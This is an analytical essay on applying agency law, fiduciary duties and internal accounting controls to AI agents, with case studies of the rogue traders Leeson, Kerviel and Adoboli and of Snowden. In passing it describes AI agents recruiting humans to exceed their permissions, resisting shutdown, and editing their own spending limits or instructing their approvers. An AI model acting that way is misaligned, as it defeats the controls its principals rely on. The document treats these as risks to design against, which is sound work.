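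The Restatement also limits when an agent may delegate work. An agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has given the agent reason to believe that the principal consents. An agent may also do so in an emergency, if it cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. An agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, so a chain of human agents has a responsible person at every link. If an AI agent starts a second one, the first cannot be held responsible for the second's conduct, and responsibility falls on whoever deployed the first.

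The consent rule carries over better, because a deployer can often configure whether an agent may create other agents or pass on its access. Even so, an agent may get help from outside the chain. Kolt cites OpenAI researchers who warned that an AI agent could send an email, which it is allowed to do, to persuade a human to do something the agent is not allowed to do.

### Does loyalty work through fear?

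In 1982 the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel explained fiduciary duties in economic terms, writing that the fiduciary principle "replaces prior supervision with deterrence". They compared it to punishing bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. Robert Sitkoff, a scholar of trust law, likewise calls deterrence the "functional core" of fiduciary obligation, because the threat of later liability leads the agent to serve the principal. The principal can therefore leave the agent alone most of the time, which saves the work of supervision.

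However, Easterbrook and Fischel's bargain, which replaces supervision with deterrence, requires a real threat. Courts can make a disloyal agent hand over the profit even if the principal lost nothing, but as the deterrence formula implies, this barely deters disloyalty when few breaches are discovered. Loss of pay, dismissal and sometimes punitive damages have to supply the rest of the sanction. If an agent minds none of these penalties, the principal gives up supervision and gets no deterrence in return.

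Other scholars think loyalty also guides people who are not calculating their chances of being caught. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, calls fiduciary duty a benchmark for interpreting instructions. Under that duty, an agent who finds a gap in the instructions should not exploit it, so the principal does not have to write out every prohibition in advance. In 2001 Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued that company directors often behave well because law and social expectations encourage them to think of themselves as trustworthy, not mainly because they fear liability.

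Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner reported in 2006 that they had found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies paid damages or settlements with their own money. If fear of paying were the main reason directors stay loyal, one would expect either more payments or much more disloyalty. But directors may also fear embarrassment and the loss of other board seats, and the count doesn't show how many disloyal directors escaped notice. The finding therefore weakens the claim that damages are the main reason for loyalty, but it doesn't establish that conscience is.

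The disagreement matters more for AI agents than for directors. If the duty of loyalty works only through fear, it has little effect on an agent with nothing to fear. If it also guides interpretation, a model might learn to read instructions as a loyal agent would, without any threat. The law describes that behavior in detail, developed over many disputes, but a developer still has to train the model to behave that way. Kolt writes that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem itself.

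### Why the usual remedies weaken

Kolt starts with incentives, which normally use the agent's self-interest to serve the principal. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximize whatever their programming tells them to.

A developer could try to make an AI agent care about money so that fines would deter it. Kolt's reply draws on the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. The developer would have created the problem that agency law exists to solve. For example, a purchasing assistant that valued its own account balance would have a reason to take kickbacks, which an assistant with no use for money would not have.

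Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Kolt argues that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it through incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case. A bonus would not prevent that kind of mistake. This part of the argument will probably become outdated first, because better models make fewer such mistakes, and the remaining failures may increasingly come from pursuing the wrong goal.

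AI agents are hard to monitor because of their speed and scale, and also because their tasks may have no clear standard of success. Drawing on Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, Kolt adds that it is circular to ask people to check a system whose purpose is to outperform people. AI monitors could keep up, but they can have the same faults as the agents they monitor, and their presence may lead people to trust the arrangement too much.

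Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalize or prevent them. This is true of an audit of last month's orders, but less true of a monitor that can hold a payment until someone has reviewed it, because the hold can prevent the problem.

Enforcement includes ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties and inflicting informal sanctions such as disgrace. The objection to incentives also applies to penalties and disgrace, because an AI agent does not by default value money, freedom or reputation. Making it value its freedom could do harm by giving it a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt cites a counterargument from Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who think that AI producers are highly sensitive to their own reputations and could train their systems to take those reputations into account.

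Kolt also objects to ending the relationship, because shutting down an agent may be very disruptive when much depends on it, and some systems may become able to resist. The first problem also arises with an employee nobody else can replace, and a principal can reduce it by keeping a backup. The second is a serious worry about very capable systems, but it concerns whether the principal can shut the system down, not whether the agent minds losing access. Kolt therefore has a strong case against sanctions but a weaker one against withdrawing authority.

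### Giving AI systems something to lose

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein take nearly the opposite approach. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider future AI systems that can pursue long-term goals of their own, some of which conflict with human goals. Current law treats such a system as property. Its owner may switch it off or retrain it at any time, even if it has behaved well, so a legal penalty can hardly leave it worse off.

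Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and AI systems would both do better by leaving each other alone than by fighting. But whatever the other side does, each does better by disabling it first, and both know this. Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs done to them. Both sides would then gain from a long series of exchanges, and a side that attacked would lose the gains from all later ones. An AI system with property could also pay damages, which would reduce the judgment-proof problem.

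Salib and Goldstein disagree with Kolt partly because they are considering a different kind of system. Kolt and Oliver warn against creating self-interest where there is little, while Salib and Goldstein start from a system that already has its own aims, so the conflict exists before anyone grants it rights. Kolt's warning is more persuasive for an assistant that buys office supplies, since a bank account could tempt it and would deter it only if it valued the money. A system already working toward private goals would at least have a use for property.

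Even then, the proposal works only if the system trusts people to respect its rights and gains more from trade than from taking what it wants by force. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain by trading. But this principle shows only that trading can be better than not trading, and a sufficiently powerful system would also consider theft. Property would also let a system accumulate resources over many years of good behavior, which is how the employee in the earlier example came to take over the firm.

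### Where responsibility falls now

Present law keeps responsibility with people and companies. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and Moffatt kept a screenshot. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

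Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. It is based on negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much authority a chatbot can have.

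California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a similar defense. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

British financial regulation reaches a similar result through supervision. On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI system.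 The firm must be able to show that it understands how autonomous the system is, what risks it creates and which controls those risks require. A supplier cannot avoid the need for a license just by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing frameworks.

The guidance also covers customers who use their own AI agents to deal with a bank. According to Albu, firms should work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from it and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Apparent authority raises the same questions for any third party dealing with an agent, but the bank has to settle them before a dispute arises.

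The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a customer's explicit consent to a payment, but it is unsettled how the rules for standing permissions apply to an AI agent that acts on its own in many settings (Payment Expert, 2026). The regulations also generally require a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorize. If an agent with permission to spend £100 spends £150, what counts as consent may therefore determine whether the customer or the bank bears the loss.

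Whoever bears the loss from an agent's unauthorized acts can respond by taking precautions. Suppose a company expects its AI agent to make unauthorized purchases costing $20,000 a year, and a $5,000 spending block would prevent them. If the company can pass the loss to its suppliers, it has no financial reason to install the block. If it must bear the loss itself, installing the block saves it $15,000. This motive weakens if the people harmed never notice or think a claim is not worth the trouble, or if the company is too poor to pay.

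Liability also gives only the company a motive to prevent further errors. The award to Moffatt gave Air Canada a reason to correct its chatbot, but it did not change the chatbot itself. Similarly, a court can make a department pay for an AI agent's $2,000 order, but the agent may place another the next morning unless someone has changed its access, instructions or training.

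## How internal control standards limit authority

Organizations use what accountants call internal controls to prevent unauthorized orders, or to catch and correct them. Governments and professional bodies have published standards for which controls an organization should have. The path of a single payment shows what each control does.

### One payment from request to ledger

A city water department needs 40 valves at $200 each. The workshop sends a request, and a purchasing clerk finds a supplier the city has never used. Before the clerk can order, a colleague in accounts must add the supplier to the list of approved vendors. The colleague checks that the company exists and confirms its bank details by calling a number the clerk did not supply. This vendor set-up stops the clerk from inventing a company and paying it, unless the colleague colludes.

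The order comes to $8,000, which is within the clerk's $10,000 limit, so the purchasing system accepts it. A few days later the warehouse counts 36 valves, but the supplier's invoice is for 40. The accounts office compares the order, receipt and invoice, a check called a three-way match, and withholds $800 for the four missing valves. Payments above $5,000 need a second approval, so a manager examines the documents for the remaining $7,200 and signs. A treasury employee who had no part in the purchase releases the money, and the accounts office records the payment in the city's ledger.

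At the end of the month, someone who neither placed the order nor made the payment compares the ledger with the bank statement, a check that accountants call reconciliation. Suppose this turns up a second payment of $7,200 for the same valves. The department can ask the supplier to return the money or, if it acts quickly, ask the bank to recall it. If the money went to a company that the clerk invented, the department may have no one to recover it from. It can then claim on fidelity insurance, which compensates employers for theft by their staff.

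| Control | Kind | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor set-up | Preventive | The clerk and the colleague who checks suppliers are not colluding |
| Order limit | Preventive | Nothing about motives, if the purchasing system enforces it |
| Three-way match | Preventive | The warehouse counts the goods instead of copying the invoice |
| Second approval | Preventive | The manager reads the documents and is willing to refuse |
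| Release | Preventive | The clerk cannot use the treasury employee's login |
| Reconciliation | Detective | The person comparing the records has nothing to hide |
| Reversal | Corrective | The recipient is reachable and still has the money |
| Fidelity insurance | Corrective | The culprit is an employee who acted dishonestly |

Most of these controls depend on the clerk's colleagues being independent and paying attention, rather than on the clerk's character. They tend to fail when approvers miss errors or when a clerk splits a purchase to stay under an order limit, as Joe did with his widgets.

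### Warrants and thresholds

The US government sets a buyer's order limit as part of a formal appointment. Under *Subpart 1.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. Each officer below the most senior level receives a certificate, usually called a warrant, that states any limits on their authority, such as a maximum contract value. The appointing official must consider the candidate's experience, training, judgment, character and reputation. An agency can end the appointment by letter, but not retroactively.

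Agencies must make these limits readily available to the public. Apparent authority can bind a private company but not the federal government, so suppliers have a reason to look up the limit before they ship anything. A senior official may ratify an unauthorized deal after delivery if the government benefited, the price was fair, the money was available when the deal was made and the deal meets several other conditions.

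Federal purchasing thresholds, unlike warrants, determine how much procedure a purchase needs, whoever makes it. An employee can usually buy without asking for competing quotes up to the micro-purchase threshold of $15,000. Agencies can use a shortened procedure up to the simplified acquisition threshold, which is $350,000 according to the *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. In emergencies such as disaster relief, the two thresholds rise to $25,000 and $1 million for purchases inside the United States.

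The micro-purchase threshold has risen sixfold from $2,500 in 1994, while consumer prices have little more than doubled, so the government has accepted more risk of a bad purchase in return for less paperwork. The White House budget office has proposed raising the threshold to $100,000 over five years, according to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Procurement Law Changes to Support Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Anyone who sets a cap for an AI agent has to make the same tradeoff with far less experience to go on.

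The government is also rewriting the whole FAR and published the first formal proposals in June 2026 (Wakeman, 2026, *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*). The rewritten text keeps written appointments with stated limits.

### Officers who repay wrong payments

Another federal control requires a certifying officer to certify that a payment is correct and legal before the government makes it. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* enforces this with a sanction, requiring an officer who certifies an improper payment to repay it personally. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Job Aid 2*, written for trainees, explains that this liability is automatic and that the officer can only ask for relief afterwards.

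GAO may relieve the officer of liability if the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. It may also do so if the officer acted in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government got value for its money. Officials who only approve a bill do not have this liability, according to GAO's *Veterans Affairs--Liability of Alexander Tripp*, though a department may give one person both jobs.

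The government enforces this rule even over small sums. In GAO's *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore--Request for Relief of Financial Liability* (2007), the officer certified card payments for a Defense Department center in Ohio. Internal auditors found that he had certified $360 for two restaurant lunches, $22.81 for disposable coffee cups and a $20 late fee from a university. Local rules prohibited buying food with the card. The center said a government lawyer had approved the lunches, but the lawyer's office denied it. The late fee came with no paperwork, and GAO held that he should have asked about it. GAO refused to relieve him of liability for any of the $402.81.

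An earlier audit had held this officer liable for buying coffee cups in 2001 and 2002. Another office excused him in March 2004, and within months he certified more coffee cups. The threat of liability did not deter him, perhaps because the first penalty cost him nothing in the end. The case does not show how many improper payments the rule deters, because GAO never sees the payments that officers refuse.

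The officer's liability is useful only because the officer can also refuse to certify a payment, a power GAO calls a critical tool. Refusing stops the payment, and the liability gives the officer a reason to refuse. An AI agent in this job could be given the same power to block payments, but a debt of $402.81 would give it no reason to use that power.

Automation strained the rule long before AI agents. In 2002 the new Transportation Security Administration planned to collect airport screeners' working hours from card swipes, and one official might have had to approve the time records of 1,000 employees. Four certifying officers asked whether GAO would excuse them if the system produced a wrong payment. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and...* (2002) answered that technology does not change who is accountable, but that whether an officer is excused depends partly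 on whether it was reasonable to trust the system. The agency should therefore test the system and give its officers documents showing that it works. In 1994 GAO had excused an officer who relied on a faulty payment tape and had no reason to suspect it.

So the officer's job has shifted from checking payments to checking evidence about the system that makes them. A person accountable for an AI agent's payments would be in much the same position.

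### COSO and generative AI

Private companies have no certifying officers, and many organize their controls around *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013). It was published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The framework groups 17 principles into five components. The control environment covers values, oversight and lines of authority. Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, and control activities are the measures taken in response, such as the order limit and the three-way match. Information and communication gets facts to the people who need them. Monitoring checks whether the other four components still work, for example whether accounts staff still perform the match.

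In February 2026 COSO published guidance on applying this framework to generative AI. Emett and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, sort the uses of AI into eight capability types:

- data extraction and ingestion
- data transformation and integration
- automated transaction processing and reconciliation
- workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution
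- judgment, forecasting and insight generation
- monitoring and continuous review
- knowledge retrieval and summarization
- human–AI collaboration

An AI agent handling the valve purchase would combine at least three of these, because it would read the invoice, match it to the order and carry the task from one step to the next.

Emett and colleagues want every AI tool to have a named human owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. They also want organizations to treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation" rather than as facts. If an agent reports that an invoice matches an order, a person or another system should confirm the match, and should check more carefully where an error would do more damage.

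They list basic controls for autonomous task execution. Under these controls, a steward takes charge of each workflow, and the organization defines which changes to the workflow need approval. Staff test how the agent routes work in unusual cases and check whether its choices break segregation of duties. They simulate routing changes before deployment, and more than one person approves any configuration change. Users can see why the agent sent a task where it did and can dispute that choice. Afterwards, staff audit the outcomes and track how often people override the agent.

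This list mostly covers who may change a workflow. It contains no spending cap and no method for deciding how much authority an agent should have. The companion list for transaction processing comes closer, since it includes written authority to post transactions, locked settings and occasional manual reconciliation. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) advises against treating the guidance as a rulebook. The guidance, like other standards, records what experienced professionals agree on. Emett and colleagues illustrate their controls with short cases, but they do not measure whether organizations that adopt them make fewer bad payments.

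### An AI agent in the clerk's place

Suppose the water department gives the clerk's job to an AI agent. The control on vendor set-up still works without changes as long as the agent cannot edit the list of suppliers. If a fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details, the accounts office's phone call to check them protects the city whether the fraudster has fooled a clerk or a model.

The $10,000 order limit also works for an agent, because the purchasing system refuses any larger order, whoever places it. But a limit on each order is enough only when orders come at a human pace. A clerk who places 20 orders a day can commit at most $200,000, while an agent that places 1,000 can commit $10 million. The department therefore also needs a ceiling on total spending per hour or per day, and someone has to be able to stop the agent when it reaches the ceiling.

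Software already performs many three-way matches, and the comparison works the same way no matter who placed the order, as long as the three records come from separate sources. If one agent writes the order, records the delivery and reads the invoice, a single misreading can make all three agree, so the agent should not be able to enter or change the warehouse count. Emett and colleagues describe a reconciliation agent that posts an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person, and several people must approve any change to the threshold.

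Second approval needs more redesign. Emett and colleagues distinguish a manager who approves a match after seeing only the AI's output from one who repeats the match on all or some of the items. A manager who sees only the output relies on the agent that the approval is supposed to check. But if the agent prepares 500 large payments a day and each takes three minutes to examine, a manager who repeats every match would need 25 hours. The department can have the manager examine a sample, raise the $5,000 threshold or bring in a second AI model. Emett and colleagues recommend comparing the outputs of independent models, though the department would have to test whether the models tend to make the same errors before counting them as two checkers.

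Keeping the release of money separate from ordering requires each agent to have its own least-privilege account. A shared login obscures who did what, just as a borrowed purchase card does. If that login can both place orders and release payment, duties are no longer segregated, even if the organization chart shows one agent for each task. The people who control the agents also need separate duties. Emett and colleagues would not let the person who configures an AI system also approve its outputs, since one administrator who controls two agents can make them agree. Palacio, a county technology analyst, argues in *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls* that no AI system should set its own objectives, approve its own actions or validate its own outputs.

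Reconciliation still detects errors, but the prospect of it may no longer deter them. It also has to happen more often, because an agent that pays one invoice twice every working day will have made about 20 duplicate payments before a monthly check finds them. In one case from the guidance, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and an AI system that estimated expenses from past invoices failed to record that month's cost. The month-end review caught the omission, but the correction ran into the following month. Deloitte suggests continuously monitoring the number and size of transactions and how often people override the system.

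The department can reverse an agent's payment just as it would a clerk's, but it also has to find out what caused the error. An agent can change suddenly in a way a clerk rarely does, because a vendor can update the underlying model without the department noticing. In another case from the guidance, a vendor's update to its text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. A quarterly check revealed the problem, and the legal team restored the previous version within 24 hours. A department can restore an old version only if it has kept a copy or its contract obliges the vendor to keep one. It should also test updates before the agent uses them, because evidence that the old version was reliable may not apply to the new one.

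Fidelity insurance is much less useful when the agent is an AI. Standard US policies typically define an employee as a natural person and cover theft, so they would not pay if an AI agent sent $7,200 to the wrong company by mistake. They also typically stop covering an employee once the employer learns that the employee has acted dishonestly, which gives the employer a reason to remove that person from the job. The department would need a policy that covers software errors, or a contract that makes the vendor pay for them.

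### Do weak controls predict fraud?

If controls work, organizations with weak ones should have more fraud. Since 2004, US law has required auditors of larger listed companies to report serious flaws in financial controls, known as material weaknesses. Accountants disagreed about whether these reports would be very informative about fraud by top managers, who can override the controls that bind everyone else.

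*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) compared auditors' reports from 2004 to 2007 with accounting frauds revealed between 2005 and 2010. It counted settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions as frauds. Among companies with a material weakness, 2.49% later had a fraud revealed, against 0.92% of similar companies without one. A separate analysis of the whole sample put the increase at 1.24 percentage points, about 78% of the average rate.

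A published weakness might prompt people to look harder for fraud. To account for this, Donelson and colleagues excluded cases in which the complaint mentioned the weakness and controlled for unusually high audit fees the following year, and the link between weaknesses and fraud remained. They also found it using a measure of fraud risk that is based on companies' accounts and does not depend on anyone having discovered a fraud. Greater detection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the study is observational.

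Weaknesses in company-wide controls, such as a poor internal audit function, accounted for the entire link between weak controls and fraud, while weaknesses in a single account or process did not predict fraud. Only five of the frauds occurred in the area where the auditor had found a specific flaw. Material weaknesses predicted frauds already under way, but not frauds that began after the period of weakness. Donelson and colleagues conclude that weak controls give managers an opportunity to commit fraud, and are not just a sign of dishonest management.

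A material weakness is a useful but unreliable warning of fraud. In the matched comparison, about 97.5% of the companies that had one had no fraud revealed later. The American Accounting Association (2017) reports that auditors had found a material weakness beforehand in only 36 of the study's 127 frauds.

The study also concerns executives who falsify accounts, not clerks who steal or AI agents that overspend, so it cannot show how much money a three-way match or second approval saves. Its closest lesson for AI agents is that executives can override a good control on a particular account because they have power over the people who operate it. An AI agent that can edit its own spending limit, or instruct the agent that approves its payments, would have similar power over its controls.

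## Traders and insiders who defeated their limits

Employees far below the top have also gained power over the controls meant to limit them, usually without anyone intending it. Official inquiries describe four cases in detail. The bank traders Nick Leeson, Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli hid bets far larger than their employers allowed, and Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

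A bank usually divides trading among a front office that makes the trades, a back office that settles and records them, and often a middle office that checks risks and profits. It also limits each trader's net position, which is purchases minus sales. A trader who has bought €100 million of shares and sold €90 million of similar ones has a net position of €10 million. The limit works only if the recorded trades are real. If a trader has bought €30 billion and enters a fictitious sale of €30 billion, the net position appears to be zero.

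### Leeson at Barings

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes the official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Leeson ran the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. He was authorized only to arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, buying on one and selling on the other to profit from small price differences. He was not allowed to bet on which way prices would move, but he did so for two and a half years. He also sold options that exposed the bank to unlimited losses.

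Leeson could hide this because he ran both the front and the back office, so nobody independent of him checked his trades. He put his losses in secret accounts and altered the records that London relied on.

The bank's internal auditors noticed the problem in August 1994. According to The Independent, their report called for Leeson to stop supervising the accounts immediately, but the auditors accepted that he would have to stay active in both offices because experienced staff were scarce. They also worried that a competitor might hire him away, the newspaper reported. Senior managers met about Singapore from October onward but did not act.

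Leeson's profits should have worried them too. Barings managers believed that his arbitrage was low-risk, yet produced over 60% of the revenue of their worldwide derivatives business. His trading also needed a great deal of cash for margin, which exchanges demand to cover possible losses. London sent £760 million, more than twice the group's capital. Singapore's inspectors found that the group's securities company received details of the margin demands every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

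In January 1995 the subsidiary's outside auditors found a gap of 7.7 billion yen, about $82 million. According to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, Leeson gave them no satisfactory explanation for two weeks. He then gave them forged documents for a deal that had never happened, and they accepted them.

At the end of 1994, the hidden losses were just over £200 million and the group had about £350 million of capital, so Barings might have survived if it had acted on the August audit by then. By 27 February the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the positions raised them to £927 million. A quarter of the gross losses arose on a single day. By the time executives came to Singapore to question Leeson, he had fled, leaving a note that read "I'm sorry", according to Treasury Today (2015).

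The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1, and a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison. The inquiry's lessons were therefore mostly for other banks. The inquiry told them to segregate duties clearly and to quickly fix the weaknesses their auditors find. It also advised the Bank of England to make more use of banks' internal audits.

### Kerviel at Société Générale

Unlike Barings, the French bank Société Générale had separate staff to process and check trades. But Kerviel had worked in the middle office from 2000 to 2005, according to *Back-office savvy aided SG fraud*, and he knew how the checks worked.

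Jérôme Kerviel's desk of eight traders at Société Générale could hold a combined net position of at most €125 million at the end of the day. By 18 January 2008, Kerviel alone had bet €49 billion that share indices would rise, almost 400 times that limit. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, found that his manager had checked the desk limit satisfactorily. The check missed his bet because he had entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out his real ones. The inspectors counted 947 of these, and he typically withdrew them before anyone asked the supposed other party for confirmation.

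The inspectors also found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading between June 2006 and January 2008, and linked 39 of them directly to the fraud. One concerned a trade that matured on a Saturday. In another, the bank's records differed from a subsidiary's by €1.1 billion, and the accounts department accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. The risk department attributed repeated breaches to familiar problems with recording trades. Kerviel lied to the people who asked, forged seven emails, and varied his methods so that he seldom had to explain himself to the same person twice.

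Most of these employees followed their procedures, which required them to clear discrepancies but seldom to verify the trader's explanation. PwC (2008), which reviewed the controls for the bank's board, concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with testing the explanation for it. Once Kerviel cancelled a suspicious trade, the discrepancy was gone and the employee's task was complete.

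Kerviel's supervisors could have worked out what he was doing, but his manager resigned in January 2007 and nobody took over daily supervision for two and a half months. Kerviel himself signed off the March earnings of his main trading account, and by the end of that month his hidden position had reached €5.5 billion. The new manager had no trading experience and did not examine the traders' positions or earnings in detail.

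Kerviel's declared earnings rose sixfold in 2007 to €43 million, 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of this to trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to trades he was allowed to make. In November the German exchange Eurex wrote to ask about his strategy, mentioning that he had bought 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department passed on Kerviel's explanations, and his manager did not react. A more senior manager brought up four times that Kerviel was reluctant to take holidays, but accepted his references to his father's death. A colleague covering for him during a holiday might have noticed the fictitious trades.

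The fraud began to come to light through an alert that Kerviel thought he had closed. On 7 January 2008, eight fictitious trades made the bank appear to face an enormous risk from one outside firm. An employee asked him about it and later admitted not having understood the answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department considered the matter closed. But the accounts department had received a copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed. On 15 January the calculation gave an absurdly high figure, and Kerviel could not remove the trades from the department's copy.

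When the accountants kept asking questions, Kerviel named a different firm as the real counterparty and supplied a forged document. At a manager's suggestion, the bank contacted that firm on Saturday 19 January and learned that the trade did not exist. The bank sold the position over three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. Hidden profit of €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion.

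A court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the bank's entire loss. In *Kerviel case* (2016), Société Générale said it would be impossible for an individual to repay that amount. An appeal court reduced it to €1 million in September 2016.

Société Générale added limits on the full value of positions, so that a fictitious sale could no longer cancel out a real purchase. According to its *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), the bank also introduced checks on cancelled trades, stronger confirmation of internal trades and a unit responsible for trading security across departments. It later began to monitor holidays, and it capped and deferred bonuses so that it could reclaim them.

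### Adoboli at UBS

The Swiss bank UBS studied the Kerviel case and still suffered a similar loss three years later. In July 2008 its risk staff reviewed whether a rogue trader could do the same at UBS. They found no weakness that a trader could systematically exploit for long, but noted that control staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded fund (ETF) business. In December 2010 a follow-up review concluded that training had improved the culture and that a recent audit made the ETF review unnecessary. Adoboli worked on the ETF desk, and by then he had been concealing unauthorized trades for two years.

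According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, the desk's net limits were $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli hid larger positions behind fictitious trades, as Kerviel had. The front-office system let him record a trade with an unnamed internal party without requiring a matching entry from that party.

A UBS computer system was meant to send supervisors reports of cancelled, amended and late trades. In April 2011 the desk moved to another division, with a new supervisor in the United States, but the ETF reports kept going to the previous supervisor. The futures reports did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the traders on the desk.

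Even the visible breaches had little effect. The desk exceeded its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011. Once, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit but reminded it to ask permission before going over the limit. Two other times, nobody took any specific action. The desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011 alone, but neither its managers nor the accountants who checked its profits asked for a detailed explanation.

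In August Adoboli asked those accountants to leave a total of $1.6 billion out of the reported profit and loss while he supposedly corrected booking errors. A junior employee agreed without adequately challenging him. A separate discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs reached a risk committee, which decided that no money was at risk, and Adoboli cleared it a week later.

On 14 September 2011, after persistent questions from an accountant, he admitted the trades in an email. UBS lost $2.3 billion. A London court sentenced him to seven years in prison, and the UK regulator fined the bank £29.7 million. UBS took back or withheld more than £34 million of pay from other employees and began extensive repairs to its controls. Burroughes (2012) reported in *FSA Fines UBS, Swiss Regulator Keeps Bank Under Watch After Rogue Trader* that the Swiss regulator restricted risk-taking at UBS's investment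 bank and barred it from making acquisitions.

### Snowden and the two-person rule

Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, first for the contractor Dell and from spring 2013 for another, Booz Allen Hamilton. He was formally bound by the "need to know" rule, under which people with a security clearance may look only at the secrets their work requires. But he had been a systems administrator, and the access rights enforced by the computers let administrators open many files they had no reason to read. The need-to-know rule therefore depended largely on his obeying it.

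The House of Representatives' intelligence committee reported in 2016 that Edward Snowden began copying files in bulk in the summer of 2012 and removed about 1.5 million documents. The journalist Barton Gellman, who had published some of the material, disputed several of the committee's other statements. The NSA told Congress in a 2014 memo that a colleague had typed a password into Snowden's computer, which gave Snowden further access. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

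The *New York Times* reported that a CIA supervisor had recorded suspicions about Snowden in 2009 that never reached his later employers, though the CIA denied filing a report that he tried to break into secret files. Officials told Reuters that the Hawaii site lacked the NSA's newest software for detecting leaks. The breach became public when the *Guardian* published the first document on 5 June 2013, after Snowden had flown to Hong Kong.

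There is no agreed estimate of the damage from Snowden's leak, which many people regard as a public service. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's mass collection of phone records, which he had revealed, went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress ended it. Whether or not Snowden served the public, the agency failed to enforce its own limit on him.

Within two weeks of the first article, NSA director Keith Alexander announced a two-person rule for systems administrators. A second qualified person would have to take part before an administrator could enter a server room or copy data to a portable drive. The military uses the same principle for nuclear weapons. This form of dual approval can stop an administrator whatever their motive, unless the second person shares it or doesn't understand what the administrator is doing.

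It is also expensive, because it takes two skilled people to do one person's job. The NSA had about 1,000 systems administrators, and in August 2013 Alexander said the agency would replace about 90% of them with automation. Three years later the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had only partially introduced some of the new controls. It had not locked all its server racks or effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

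### What the cases have in common

| Person | Formal limit | Access that defeated it | What reassured supervisors | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson | Arbitrage only | Control of the back office | High profits at supposedly low risk | Growing cash demands, then his flight |
| Kerviel | €125 million net for the desk | Could enter and cancel unconfirmed trades | High profits and plausible explanations | A saved copy of the data and a call to the counterparty |
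| Adoboli | $50 million net overnight | Could book trades with an unnamed internal party | Rising revenue and plausible explanations | An accountant's questions, then his confession |
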